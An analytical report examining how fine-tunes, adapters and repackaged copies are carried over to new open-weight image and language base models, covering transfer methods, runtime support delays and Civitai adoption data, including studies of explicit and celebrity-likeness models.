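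The same team addressed this later in the year in *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning in Diffusion Models* (Farhadzadeh, Das and colleagues, 2025). Their new method, ProLoRA, also carries over the part of an ordinary adapter that lies outside the base's own directions. They moved adapters for particular subjects, such as one dog or one backpack, from SDXL to SSD-1B, a smaller model derived from it. Likeness to the subject scored 0.352 with no adapter, 0.475 with the old adapter copied into the most similar layers, 0.501 with ProLoRA, and 0.539 with a newly trained adapter. Copying therefore recovered about two thirds of the benefit of a new adapter, and ProLoRA about four fifths.

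Both methods stayed within one model family, either Stable Diffusion 1.5 and its variants or SDXL and its variants. *LoRA-X* estimates that transfer is harder between the two families than within either, and calls training-free transfer across architectures a challenge for future research. *DART* (2026), which reuses adapters in fast video models without training, warns that an adapter can keep its mathematical properties through conversion and still lose its effect on the picture, so somebody has to look at the output.

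### Training again

The remaining option is to keep the data and the recipe and train again on the new base. By Batifol's estimate, retraining an image style takes so few resources that conversion saves little. *FREE-Switch* (2026) trained adapters for SDXL in 1,000 steps, with one picture per step.

*Heirloom* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) compared copying, conversion and retraining on language models small enough for a phone. Each of 19 users had an adapter, trained on their own history, to tag films as they would, choosing from 15 tags. The researchers moved these adapters across a minor update of Qwen3 and across changes to a new generation. The table gives average percentage accuracy for three of the moves.

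| Method | Minor update of Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B to Qwen3.5-4B | Phi-3.5-mini to Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model with the user's adapter | 58.9 | 58.9 | 57.0 |
| New base with a general film-tagging adapter | 44.5 | 46.7 | 43.3 |
| Old adapter copied unchanged | 51.6 | does not fit | does not fit |
| Old adapter converted | not tested | not tested | 8.9 |
| New adapter trained on the user's own tags | 58.3 | 61.2 | 57.2 |
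| New adapter trained on the old model's answers | 58.1 | 59.5 | 56.7 |

The minor update changed only the weights, not the design, but copying the adapter still lost 7 points. It also turned 23 per cent of the old model's correct answers into wrong ones. The copied adapter kept about half of personal training's advantage over the general adapter, which may be enough for someone who wants a rough version on release day.

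The new base scored 26.3 per cent without an adapter and did worse with the converted one. Chen and colleagues had to write the conversion themselves from a published method, because the available code didn't support the two Phi models. The failure may therefore reflect problems with their version as well as with the method.

Retraining matched or beat the old model after both changes of generation and came within a point of it after the minor update. Retraining the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 took 10 minutes on a phone. If the user's tags were gone but the film descriptions remained, training on tags from the old model worked nearly as well but took 38 minutes. Black Forest Labs similarly used its old style adapters to generate new training pictures. If the film descriptions were gone too, using public ones gave results 1 to 2 points below the old model.

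The old model is a poorer substitute for the original data on open-ended tasks. For writing headlines in a user's style, training on the user's real headlines worked clearly better than training on the old model's imitations, though training on the imitations still preserved most or all of what the old model had learned.

Retraining is a bigger burden when datasets are large or there are many adapters. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ReLoRA*, estimate that training one language-model adapter takes about four hours on a data-centre graphics card, so a company with 2,000 adapters would need 8,000 hours of card time for every new base. To simulate an update to the base, they trained Llama 3.1 8B further on other data. On a task with almost 400,000 training examples, a new adapter trained from scratch then took 71 hours to reach the target accuracy, while one that started from a weighted mix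 of the old adapter and the base's own changes took eight.

Studies disagree on whether the old weights make a good starting point for further training. Xu and colleagues found that they do, and Lin and colleagues found the same even where the transferred weights had at first lowered scores. The last OLMo 2 snapshot, which had dropped to 19.6 with the earliest Δ, reached 78.6 after training, compared with 75.5 when it started without any Δ. But Chen and colleagues found that starting from the copied personal adapter gave slightly worse results than starting from the general film-tagging adapter, and much worse results when the old model supplied the answers.

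The results probably differ because the studies compared the old weights with different things. Chen and colleagues used a general adapter that was made for the new base and could already tag films, while the other two studies used an adapter or model with no training on the task. Xu and colleagues' simulated updates were also fairly small. For a hobbyist with no ready-made adapter for the new base, the old weights are probably worth trying if they load.

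| Route | What it needs | Cost and time | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse the old weights unchanged | The same shapes and a closely related base | Almost nothing | From as good as proper tuning to worse than no modification |
| Convert the old weights | Both bases and a method that supports them | One matching or training job per pair of bases, then little for each modification | Often close to retraining between close relatives in image models, poor elsewhere |
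| Train again | The data, or the old model to recreate it | Minutes to days for each adapter | Usually the best, and possible on any base that software can train |

### What to expect from a new release

Modifications should return soonest after a minor version that keeps the old design. Existing adapters load immediately, and some will be good enough to use while their makers train better ones. Modifications should take longer to return when a new model in the same family has an altered design, such as a smaller model cut down from a larger one. Old adapters may not load on it, but conversion can work well if somebody has written a tool for that pair of models. A new architecture should take longest, since nearly everything needs retraining and nobody can start until software supports the model.

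A model's name doesn't reliably show where it belongs in this order. Qwen3.5 sounds like a minor update to Qwen3, but its 4-billion-parameter model has 32 layers instead of 36, uses a different kind of attention in three quarters of them, and has a vocabulary of 248,000 entries, up from about 152,000. The configuration file published with a model shows such changes on release day, but not how much the weights have moved in further training, which is what ruined transfer between the distant OLMo 2 snapshots. Anyone who has both models can check this by testing a few old adapters on the new one.

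Whether a modification is converted or retrained also affects who can restore it on the new base. Once a conversion tool exists, one person can convert hundreds of adapters without asking their makers. Retraining usually depends on the maker, or on somebody willing to recreate the data, so adapters become available at different times and many may never be remade.

Some modifications don't need to be carried over. The Sinhala fine-tune of Llama 3.0 had no purpose on Llama 3.1 because the new base was already better at Sinhala. In a study of carry-over lag, this fine-tune would look the same as a modification that people wanted but couldn't move.

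## How soon does software support a new model?

People can't retrain an adapter for a new base model, or use it with that model, until their software supports the model. Most of this software already exists if the model has a familiar design. When the design is new, data-centre software may be ready on release day while software for home computers takes weeks or months.

### The software chain

A runtime is the program that runs a model. It supplies the architecture, which specifies the calculations to do with the weights and their order. vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp are open-source runtimes. The first two are for servers, while llama.cpp runs models on ordinary computers, even ones without a graphics card. llama.cpp reads its own file format, GGUF, so somebody must first convert the developer's files, usually quantising them at the same time. Most people use a runtime through an interface,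 such as a chat window or an image generator. Training programs make fine-tunes and adapters.

| Modification | Needed to make it | Needed to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune or adapter | A training program that supports the new architecture | A runtime, and for llama.cpp a converter too |
| Repackaged copy | A converter | A runtime that can read the converted file |
| Structural control for images | A training program and many example pictures | An image program that loads the control together with the base |

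A repackaged copy with its safeguards removed needs the same converter and runtime as any other copy.

People can publish a copy of a model before anyone can run it. Soon after the release of Kimi K3, a large language model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, a user published conversion files for it with the warning "Nothing here runs yet". *Kimi K3 GGUF*, on Hugging Face, explains that llama.cpp had no code for the model's architecture, so it could not load any GGUF file of K3. A study that measured the time to the first repackaged copy could count such an upload and record almost no lag.

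Early files may also need replacing. GrEarl offered a text-only version in another *Kimi K3 GGUF*. On 28 July 2026, one day after the weights came out, GrEarl regenerated it to match code that the llama.cpp developers were still reviewing.

Software that supports a base model may not support every model made from it. Weekly Project News' *Weekly GitHub Report for Llama.cpp* (2026), a machine-written digest, describes a user who could convert a base model to GGUF but not a fine-tune of it. The likely cause was a change to the fine-tune's tokenizer, the component that splits text into the pieces a model processes.

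### Familiar designs

In November 2025 a user asked the llama.cpp developers to support VibeThinker-1.5B, a small reasoning model. According to Weekly Project News' report for that week (2025), others replied that the model has the same architecture as Qwen2.5, which llama.cpp already ran. The only thing missing was a chat template, which marks where each message in a conversation starts and ends.

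llama.cpp needed little extra work to support Mistral Small 4. In the changelog of *llama-cpp-pydist*, a PyPI package that bundles llama.cpp for Python, the developer who added the model in March 2026 describes it as the same as Mistral Large 3. Mistral Large 3 uses an architecture that llama.cpp already had for DeepSeek.

Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2 series also builds on a DeepSeek design, according to vLLM's *Kimi K2.6*. The changes listed in gabriellarson's *Model : Add support for Kimi-K2* mostly concern conversion and the tokenizer. One raises llama.cpp's limit on experts to 384. Experts are parallel sections of a model, only a few of which process any given piece of text. Programmers who wrote code for DeepSeek's models had therefore already done most of the work of supporting later models from two other companies.

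### New designs on servers

Kimi K3, for example, needs new code because it stores earlier text differently from most language models. Most models store values for every token (a word or part of a word) they have read. If two requests begin with the same text, the runtime can reuse the stored values for the shared part. Most of K3's layers instead keep one fixed-size block of memory and overwrite it at every token. The runtime can return to an earlier point only if it saved a copy of the block there, and saving one at every token would quickly fill the memory. According to *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), vLLM instead saves a copy at the end of each prompt, for any opening passage that appears a second time, and, if the operator wishes, at regular intervals.

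vLLM had this working on 27 July 2026, the day Moonshot released the weights. So did SGLang, according to LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026). LMSYS, which publishes SGLang's announcements, also had K3 working that day in Miles, a program for training models by reinforcement learning. Anyone with enough hardware could therefore both run K3 and train it further from the first day.

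vLLM's first version of Kimi K3 support was awkward to install. It came only as Docker images, which are ready-made bundles of software, because it relied on unreleased versions of other programs. LMCache's *Kimi K3*, a guide to a companion program, warned that no stable version of vLLM supported the model yet. Stable support came with vLLM 0.27.0, and the release notes list separate changes for K3's core code, chat format and compressed versions.

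Other new models have had same-day support. vLLM (2026) announced it for MiniMax M3 on 12 June, and LMSYS (2026) for the largest Qwen3.8 model on 12 August. The software's makers have no reason to advertise which models they did not support on release day. Their announcements therefore show that same-day support for a new architecture is possible, but not how often it happens.

### New designs on home computers

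Support for Alibaba's Qwen3-Next took much longer to reach home computers. The model was among the first Qwen models to combine ordinary layers with layers that keep a fixed-size memory. vLLM (2025) announced support on 11 September 2025. More than five weeks later, llama.cpp could still run the model only with unfinished code. In *Qwen3 Next 80B A3B Instruct GGUF*, lefromage published compressed copies made on 19 October and told users to download and build that code themselves.

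The standard version of llama.cpp probably supported the model by the end of November. The public summary of the developers' final change, *model : Qwen3 Next*, gives no absolute date, but LLM Daily (2025) reported on 29 November that the company Unsloth had made a compressed version of the model for consumer hardware. LLM Daily is a weak source, because it says that compression cut the model from 80 billion parameters to 3 billion, when 3 billion is the number used for each token. If its date is right, home users waited about 11 weeks longer than server operators.

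Much of the delay seems to come from how the two programs work. vLLM took ready-made code for the new layers from a library called Flash Linear Attention. llama.cpp has its own code for each mathematical operation and runs on many kinds of hardware, so its developers may have to write the same operation several times. For example, the Qwen3-Next code uses SOLVE_TRI, an operation that solves a set of equations. According to Weekly Project News, the developers added a version for NVIDIA graphics cards on 28 November, about twice as fast as the one for ordinary processors. Another proposal that week covered Vulkan, which works with cards from several makers.

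Even then the model ran poorly for some people. In February 2026 a user of Qwen3-Coder-Next, a programming model with the same architecture, reported getting 7.7 tokens per second on an ordinary processor, but had expected at least 20. Weekly Project News also lists crashes and replies that stopped too early. The developers were still optimising llama.cpp for the architecture that month.

Kimi K3 reached software for home use sooner. Unfinished code existed within a day, and Unsloth's *Kimi K3* describes building on it to add image support and fix several faults. The standard version of llama.cpp apparently supported K3 by early September, since 0dev's *llama.cpp Release b10853 Adds Recurrent-State Rollback Support for Kimi-K3* reports an improvement in how it handled the model. That summary is machine-written. It doesn't give the date support first arrived, so six weeks is an upper limit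 on how long it took.

| Model | Program | Support by | Wait after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | vLLM | 11 September 2025 | Little or none |
| Qwen3-Next | llama.cpp | 29 November 2025, probably | About 11 weeks |
| Gemma 4 | llama.cpp | 2 April 2026, without audio | Apparently none |
| MiniMax M3 | vLLM | 12 June 2026 | None |
| Kimi K3 | vLLM and SGLang | 27 July 2026 | None |
| Kimi K3 | llama.cpp | Early September 2026 | Six weeks at most |
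| Qwen3.8, largest model | SGLang | 12 August 2026 | None |

Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a smaller model in the last family, followed the same course as Qwen3-Next. vumpt's *Qwen3.8 Flash Next GGUF* is a copy of the model that at first needed unfinished llama.cpp code. In late August, 0dev's *llama.cpp Merges Support for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next Model* reported that the standard version of llama.cpp could run it. People who can build a program from source may therefore be using a model weeks before those who wait for an ordinary update.

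A compressed copy of a model may load and still perform badly. Unsloth compared compressed copies of K3 by perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a test text, where 1 is perfect. The full-quality model scored 1.46 and Unsloth's smallest copy scored 2.58. A slightly larger copy from another publisher scored 54.56, which suggests compression badly damaged it. Unsloth was comparing its own work with a rival's, but a small bias in the test could not explain so large a gap.

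### Gemma 4, from first code to working copies

Software for running models on home computers can also support a new model immediately, as it did with Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google. In *model: support gemma 4*, ngxson (2026) proposed the code for llama.cpp on 2 April 2026 and added it to the program the same day. The code handled text and images but not audio.

Users of Unsloth's software still got an error because its installer fetched the latest numbered release of llama.cpp, which the developers had issued just before adding Gemma 4. Unsloth changed the installer to build the newest code instead, which caused new errors on some computers. It switched back to numbered releases when one with Gemma 4 came out later that day. The Python package got the Gemma 4 code on 3 April, and a smaller program called Hypura got it on 7 April.

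By then Hypura's developer could include seven further fixes. Some corrected the way llama.cpp split text into tokens, and one corrected the chat template. Another reversed a setting that controls whether the program adds a marker at the start of the text. A reviewer had questioned that setting in the original code. llama.cpp's developers also had to make it handle GGUF files already created with the wrong setting. Support for Gemma 4 was running in less than a day but took most of a week to become reliable.

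### Does early access shorten the wait?

Developers can give maintainers of popular software early access to a model's design or weights. Five days before Kimi K3's release, vLLM (2026) reported that its team was working with Moonshot and the chip companies NVIDIA and AMD to finish the integration. Moonshot had announced the model the week before. The zero-day lag therefore leaves out at least five days of work before the release.

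Gemma 4's support probably had a similar start. ngxson proposed it under the title of a routine bug fix and added the model's name only after the code was merged. ngxson could hardly have written and tested so much code in a few hours, so they presumably had details of the model beforehand and withheld its name until Google announced it. For Mistral Small 4, the developer openly thanks the Mistral team for its help.

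None of this shows how long the work would have taken without help. The best comparison is Qwen3-Next. vLLM supported it on day one with help from Alibaba's Qwen team, NVIDIA, IBM and Red Hat, while llama.cpp took about 11 weeks. But llama.cpp had more code to write, so early access can't account for the whole difference.

The maintainers' early access benefits everyone else once they publish their code. Umans, a hosting company that had no arrangement with Moonshot, reports in *Kimi K3 from day zero* that it downloaded the weights on 27 July, at the same time as the public, and served the model that day using the support in vLLM and SGLang. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, counted seven providers offering K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter on the same date, though some may have had partnerships with Moonshot.

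### Shared code and AI-written code

vLLM reused existing code to support K3. Its method for saving copies of K3's memory at intervals grew out of work on DeepSeek V4 and some other models. To prepare data for K3's new layers, vLLM first used code written for a related kind of layer, which was enough to get the model working. Purpose-built code later cut this step from 870 to 34 microseconds, but made the whole model only 6 per cent faster in the setting tested.

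A model's developer can also publish parts of the software. Moonshot released fast code for K3's new layers together with the model's weights, as The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports. An independent programmer improved the code for one type of NVIDIA card, and vLLM's team tested the improvements on another type and adopted them within a day.

Developers can sometimes support a new model by reusing existing code. For example, vLLM can run VaultGemma through the model code in Hugging Face's Transformers library. When llama.cpp's developers added support for Qwen3.5 in February 2026, they could reuse the image component they had for Qwen3-VL.

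Shared code may also explain why K3 reached llama.cpp faster than Qwen3-Next. Moonshot had used the same kind of layer in an earlier model, Kimi Linear. A programmer proposed llama.cpp support for Kimi Linear in late November 2025, and a different version of that work went into build b7957, probably in early February 2026. That work, which took about ten weeks, would have left much less to do for K3, though there is no public record of how much time it saved.

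AI writes some of this code. Three maintainers of modified versions of llama.cpp credited Claude Opus 4.6 as a co-author when they added support for Gemma 4 between 3 and 6 April 2026. One of them also had to rewrite parts of the code for older NVIDIA software. All three were adapting existing code, which is easier than supporting a new architecture from scratch. AI probably speeds up that harder work too, but the fall from 11 weeks for Qwen3-Next to six or fewer for K3 doesn't establish this, because K3 had a head start from Kimi Linear.

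### Image software

Image models depend on a similar chain of software. Training programs differ in which base models they support, so one program may support a base that another can't handle.

According to Releasebot's *Civitai Release Notes* (2026), Civitai added a second training program, Kohya, to its online service in the week to 20 November 2026. Civitai offers Kohya training for Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL, Flux.1 and two other models, but not for FLUX.2 [klein], even though it already offered adapter training for that model. Kohya itself may support more models than Civitai has selected.

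Civitai added image generation and adapter training for MiniMax H3 Image in the same week. A hosted service like Civitai controls both the runtime and the training program, so it can launch them together. The notes don't include the model's release date, so it's unclear how long after release this support arrived.

Structural controls need training as well as software support. ControlNet, the best-known example, is a trained network attached to the base model that lets a user fix the layout of a picture with an outline, a depth map or the pose of a figure. Even when an image program has the code to load a ControlNet, somebody must train one on many pairs of pictures and guides, which is a larger job than making a style adapter. Controls are therefore likely to arrive later than the first adapters, but nobody appears to have compiled the dates when training programs and ControlNets first worked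 with SDXL, Flux and their successors.

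## How quickly did image-model communities move to new bases?

Communities usually had some modifications working on a new image base within days or weeks of its release. Most modifications took much longer to move, and communities largely skipped one base. The evidence comes mainly from Civitai, which opened in November 2022. Researchers who were counting abusive models collected most of it, and they recorded each model's base only in passing.

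| Base | Weights released | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x | August to October 2022 | First in the series |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 24 November 2022 | New text encoder, filtered training data |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 7 December 2022 | Looser filter |
| SDXL | July 2023 | Larger network, two text encoders |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | June 2024 | Transformer in place of the U-Net |
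| FLUX.1 | August 2024 | New developer, also a transformer |
| FLUX.2 | From November 2025 | New text encoder |

### Stable Diffusion 2.0

Stable Diffusion 2.0 came out three months after the first version. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release* describes two changes that later caused trouble. The company replaced OpenAI's CLIP, the text encoder in versions 1.x, with OpenCLIP, which the nonprofit LAION had trained on public data. The text encoder turns a prompt into numbers that guide the picture. Stability AI also filtered adult content out of the training pictures.

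The filter used a program that estimated how likely each picture was to be unsafe. Microsoft, which hosts a copy of the model's documentation, gives the cut-off as 0.1, so Stability AI removed any picture that the program rated more than 10 per cent likely to be unsafe.

Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Version 2* says that the company trained 2.0 from scratch, so existing fine-tunes could not be expected to transfer, even though the image network was about the same size as before. But there was little to transfer in November 2022. Stability AI reported that the first version had inspired hundreds of other models, a very small number by later standards.

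For users, the main loss was prompts that had worked before. Willison (2022) wrote five days after 2.0's release that many old tricks no longer worked, notably adding the name of the fantasy artist Greg Rutkowski to get a better picture. He recommended an article by Max Woolf on negative prompts, which tell the model what to leave out, and on combining them with textual inversion, which teaches a model a new concept by attaching it to a made-up word. Somebody had therefore probably made an add-on for 2.0 within five days, which makes it a quick success if judged by the time to its first derivative.

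Many users hated Stable Diffusion 2. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests* reports accusations of censorship and a group's plan to crowdfund models without restrictions. Emad Mostaque, Stability AI's founder, replied that an open model could not include both children and explicit material, and that users could add what they missed by fine-tuning. A user quoted by Creative Bloq told others not to worry because modified versions would soon restore what the filter had removed.

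The loss of artists' names may have angered users more than the loss of explicit pictures. *Stable Diffusion 2 Is Not What Users Expected—Or Wanted*, an Algorithmic Bridge newsletter article based partly on the main users' forum, says it made people angriest and claims that Stability AI had deleted the names from the picture labels. Mostaque denied restricting artists on purpose. He told users that the data behind OpenAI's encoder had contained plenty of artists and celebrities, and LAION's did not. Meyer (2022), in *Stable Diffusion’s push to develop A.I. ‘art’ technology*, suspected that the company also wanted to avoid lawsuits. On either account, the adult-content filter did not stop the artists' names from working.

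Stability AI released version 2.1 13 days after 2.0. In *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022), the company admitted that the filter had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", which made ordinary pictures of people harder to produce. It raised the cut-off to 0.98, so the filter rejected only near-certain matches, and trained 2.0 further on the larger collection. The company promised better anatomy and said many old prompts would work again, but it kept the new encoder.

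### How much was the filter to blame?

In *Video Deepfake Abuse*, Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) counted the models on Civitai for three generations of Stable Diffusion. They report the number tagged as sexually explicit and the ratio of explicit to non-explicit models. Dividing the number by the ratio gives a rough count of the non-explicit models.

| Base | Explicit models | Ratio of explicit to other models | Other models (calculated) |
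|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x | 37,075 | 0.49 | about 75,700 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.x | 186 | 0.20 | about 930 |
| SDXL | 19,015 | 0.69 | about 27,600 |

The pictures people posted show the same gap. Searches for three explicit terms returned at least 179,345 results for Stable Diffusion 1.x and 300,000 for SDXL, but only 128 for 2.x. The user quoted by Creative Bloq was wrong about what would happen. Fine-tuners could put explicit content back into 2.x, but only a few did, because 1.5 could already produce it.

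Kamachee and colleagues present this as a success for filtering, but acknowledge that the new architecture or the community's preferences may also have contributed. The last column of the table suggests that these other causes mattered a lot. Explicit models were about 200 times rarer for 2.x than for 1.x, but other models were also about 80 times rarer. If the filter had put off only people who wanted explicit pictures, these other models should have been about as common as before.

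If 2.x had the same mix of models as 1.x, its 930 harmless models would have come with about 456 explicit ones. There were 186, so the filter's most direct effect might account for 270 missing models. The other 36,600 or so were part of a broader shortfall across all kinds of models. Some of that gap reflects how long people had to build on each base, since 2.x was Stability AI's newest image base for only eight months, while people have been making models for 1.5 since 2022.

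This calculation probably understates the filter's effect, because the filter also removed many ordinary pictures of people and so made 2.0 worse at drawing people, which is what most users wanted. Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, found the tag "character" on half of all Civitai models and "woman" on 29 per cent. People who make explicit models may also write guides and tools that others use, so a base that loses them becomes less attractive to everyone else.

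Forum posts don't establish whether people abandoned 2.0 mainly because it couldn't produce explicit content. Kamachee and colleagues quote a user who gave that reason, but another post they quote complains equally about celebrities and artists, and they chose these posts to illustrate an argument. In the week of the release, before anyone knew that the base would fail, The Algorithmic Bridge found more anger on the forum about the artists. According to Wagner and Cetinic, Civitai rated 41 per cent of the images posted there in January 2023 as unsuitable for a general audience, so most of the images were not the kind the filter was meant to remove.

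Version 2.1 is an imperfect test of the filter's effect, because Stability AI loosened the filter and left the encoder alone. The counts for 2.x include 2.1, so it clearly did not win users back, which is evidence against the strict cut-off as the only cause. But 2.1 was still trained on filtered data, so users who objected to any filtering would have been no happier with it, and it inherited its predecessor's bad reputation. *Image-Perfect Imperfections* (2024), which compared pictures from 1.5, 2.1 and SDXL, found that 2.1 was less likely than 1.5 to produce explicit pictures from explicit prompts. Prompts about art could still produce nudity.

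SDXL was also incompatible with older adapters and used an OpenCLIP encoder, yet people made tens of thousands of models for it, so a break in compatibility isn't enough to keep people from adopting a base. However, SDXL brought back OpenAI's CLIP alongside the new encoder and made larger images. Kamachee and colleagues believe Stability AI also went back to training on explicit material, though the company's technical report doesn't cover this. Because so much changed at once, SDXL's popularity could support either explanation.

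A base model can still be widely adopted after its training data has been filtered. Alibaba reported filtering explicit material from the training data of its Wan 2.1 video model, though it didn't disclose how strict the filter was. Kamachee and colleagues found that, among ten families of open video models, Wan 2.x accounted for 41 per cent of harmless and 62 per cent of explicit search results on Civitai and an archive of Civitai's models.

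The training-data filter probably hurt Stable Diffusion 2.0 more than the raw counts show, because of its effect on ordinary pictures of people. The new text encoder probably did as much damage in the first weeks, or more, because users noticed that their prompts had stopped working. Separating the two effects properly would require a version of 2.0 with the old encoder and filtered data, or one with the new encoder and unfiltered data.

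### How long old bases last

When SDXL arrived in July 2023, the old base was much harder to leave. *Open-Source-AI-Generated Images* (2024) counted 87,042 models on Civitai by mid-December 2023, 84.4 per cent of them LoRA-type adapters. That is about 73,000 adapters in little more than a year. Most must have been for Stable Diffusion 1.5 or its close relatives, since SDXL was only five months old.

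*A LoRA is Worth a Thousand Pictures* (Liu, Takikawa and Jacobson, 2024) gives the clearest breakdown by base model. The current version uses figures from May 2025, when Civitai had more than 225,000 add-on models, 97 per cent of them LoRAs. Although SDXL had been out for 22 months, Stable Diffusion 1.5 was still the most popular base, with 31 per cent of the LoRAs. Variants of SDXL came second with 25 per cent.

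These figures count all the adapters that had accumulated on the site rather than those people were making at the time, so they can't show when users moved from one base to the next. Thirty-one per cent is about 68,000 adapters, fewer than the total already on Civitai at the end of 2023. Even if users had stopped making adapters for 1.5 that winter, the old base might still have held nearly a third of the stock in May 2025.

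Other evidence shows that people kept working on 1.5. *Customization under Fire* (2026) reports 261 new adapters for it on LibLib, a Chinese hub, in one month between July and August 2025, almost three years after the base came out. That is few compared with the roughly 11,000 models a month that Civitai was adding across all bases in 2024, but the figure covers only one hub.

Civitai also still supports Stable Diffusion 1.5 users. The release notes collected by Releasebot list 1.5 among the bases that the site's Kohya training option covers, but they don't list Stable Diffusion 2 or 3. A site has little reason to support such an old base in a new product unless customers want it.

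Under SDXL, the same notes list Pony, Illustrious and NoobAI, community fine-tunes that became bases themselves, with adapters made specially for them. Many users who left 1.5 therefore moved to another user's version of SDXL instead of the one Stability AI had released. Whether SDXL had overtaken 1.5 by May 2025 may depend on how one counts these offshoots. Liu and colleagues don't say which variants their 25 per cent includes, while Wagner and Cetinic treat Pony as separate from SDXL.

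Their study is the largest count of Civitai models with a published breakdown by type. They used the site's data interface to collect records of 231,252 models, as of 19 January 2025, and more than 40 million images. Only 9,948 of the models could generate images on their own, while the other 221,304 were adapters that needed a base model. Most of the ten most downloaded standalone models derived from Stable Diffusion 1.5 or SDXL. Older models have had more time to accumulate downloads, so this ranking too reflects past use more than what users were choosing in 2025.

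Public uploads also miss most of the adapters that people train. Kamachee and colleagues cite Civitai's figure of 446,000 adapters trained on its service in 2024. A comparison of the two Civitai studies shows that the site gained only about 144,000 models of all kinds between December 2023 and January 2025, including some trained elsewhere. Users can therefore have published at most a third of the adapters they trained on the site, so a move to a new base may begin well before it appears in uploads.

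### Flux and the jump of August 2024

Civitai temporarily banned models based on Stable Diffusion 3 in June 2024 because of doubts about its licence. Black Forest Labs released Flux less than two months later, and users took it up quickly. Adapters for it appeared on Civitai in the month of its release. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) reports that Hugging Face had more than 3,000 Flux variants by January 2025. The main version of Flux had 1.1 million downloads a month there, about a third as many as Stable Diffusion 1.5.

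Hawkins and colleagues studied how easily people could find models that imitate identifiable individuals. They collected all 34,439 Civitai models tagged "Celebrity", which had almost 15 million downloads. Monthly uploads jumped in August 2024 and reached almost 2,400 that December. The researchers suggest that Flux caused the increase.

They then searched Civitai and Hugging Face for models with "Stable Diffusion", "SD" or "Flux" in the name and dropped those with few downloads. On Civitai, they kept only LoRA adapters with at least 250 downloads, which left 3,072 for Flux and 7,119 for Stable Diffusion. They sorted these by hand, using the adapters' names and descriptions. Identifiable people were the subject of 35 per cent of the Flux adapters and 11 per cent of the Stable Diffusion ones. Among Flux adapters uploaded in December 2024, the share was 44.3 per cent.

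A jump in the month of a release doesn't prove that the release caused it. Civitai was already growing fast. In *Civiverse*, De Rosa Palmini, Wagner and Cetinic (2024) found that the number of images posted each month rose from 405,920 in October 2023 to 1,853,760 in April 2024, before Flux existed. Steady growth wouldn't produce a sudden jump, but a few busy uploaders easily could. Hawkins and colleagues found that one user had uploaded 975 of the "Celebrity" models. If someone like that published a backlog in August, the chart would show a jump whatever base they used.

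The simplest way to check whether Flux caused the August jump would be to split that month's uploads by base model, which Civitai records. If Flux was the cause, most of the extra models should be Flux adapters, and uploads for the older bases should have stayed level or fallen. The published figures allow only a rough comparison. The closer search found 1,085 Flux adapters of identifiable people on Civitai from August to December, or about 217 a month, while there were almost 2,400 "Celebrity" uploads in December alone. The true number of Flux adapters must be higher, because the search missed any without "Flux" in the name and any with few downloads, but the adapters it found are too few to explain most of the uploads.

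Hawkins and colleagues also argue that Flux's transformer design made it cheaper to customise with adapters. That may be true, but adapters already made up more than four fifths of Civitai's models in December 2023, so better pictures seem a likelier reason for people to choose Flux.

Selecting models by name makes the comparison between the families unreliable. For most of Civitai's history, Stable Diffusion was the obvious base, so makers had little reason to mention it in adapter names, while someone publishing a Flux adapter had to warn users that it wouldn't work with their existing model. Based on Liu and colleagues' figures, Civitai had roughly 122,000 adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL in May 2025, but the sample contains only 7,119. The minimum number of downloads and, to a lesser extent, the five months between the two counts explain some of this difference, but many adapters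 must be missing because of their names. The ratio of 3,072 to 7,119 therefore can't show how much of the community's work had moved to Flux.

The same bias affects the shares of models that depict identifiable people. The researchers say such models are typically named after the person depicted. Older ones with only the person's name in the title are missing from the Stable Diffusion sample, which lowers the 11 per cent figure. *Open-Source-AI-Generated Images* gives a better figure for the period before Flux because it covers the whole site. Civitai had flagged 15.53 per cent of its models as depicting real people. Flux's 35 per cent is still more than twice that, but the difference is smaller than the sample suggests.

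The rise to 44.3 per cent by December is also hard to interpret because adapters uploaded that month had little time to reach the 250-download minimum, so the sample includes only those that reached it quickly. It is hard to tell which way this biases the result. In the whole Flux sample, adapters of identifiable people averaged 665 downloads and the others 1,367, so the minimum may have excluded more adapters of identifiable people.

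Wagner and Cetinic's data suggest that Flux did little to change the overall mix of adapters. About 15 per cent imitated particular people in January 2025, nearly the same share as at the end of 2023. The number of these adapters more than doubled over those 13 months, but so did the number of other adapters on the site. People who made adapters of real people may have moved to Flux sooner than other users, which would fit both the high share among Flux adapters and the flat share overall. If so, different groups on the same site have different carry-over lags.

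### Civitai changes its rules

Until 2025, Civitai allowed models of real people as long as their advertising pictures were not suggestive. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) describes the site as similarly lenient with paid requests. On some requests for a real person's likeness, the site displayed a notice that allowed only non-sexual, non-commercial use and explained how that person could ask for removal.

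In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies and new regulations, Civitai banned models designed to recreate real people. Kamachee and colleagues report that users responded by archiving more than 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face. That is about a seventh of the number Hawkins and colleagues had counted. Hugging Face's rules prohibited many of these uploads, but some stayed up for nearly five months despite repeated complaints.

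Deleted models also remained available elsewhere. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) examined explicit models that users of an anonymous forum had shared through an archive. Almost all had first appeared on Civitai or Hugging Face. The original site had deleted 63.0 per cent of them at least once, but people could still download them. The sample includes only models that somebody chose to save and share, so the figure doesn't show what proportion of all deleted models survive.

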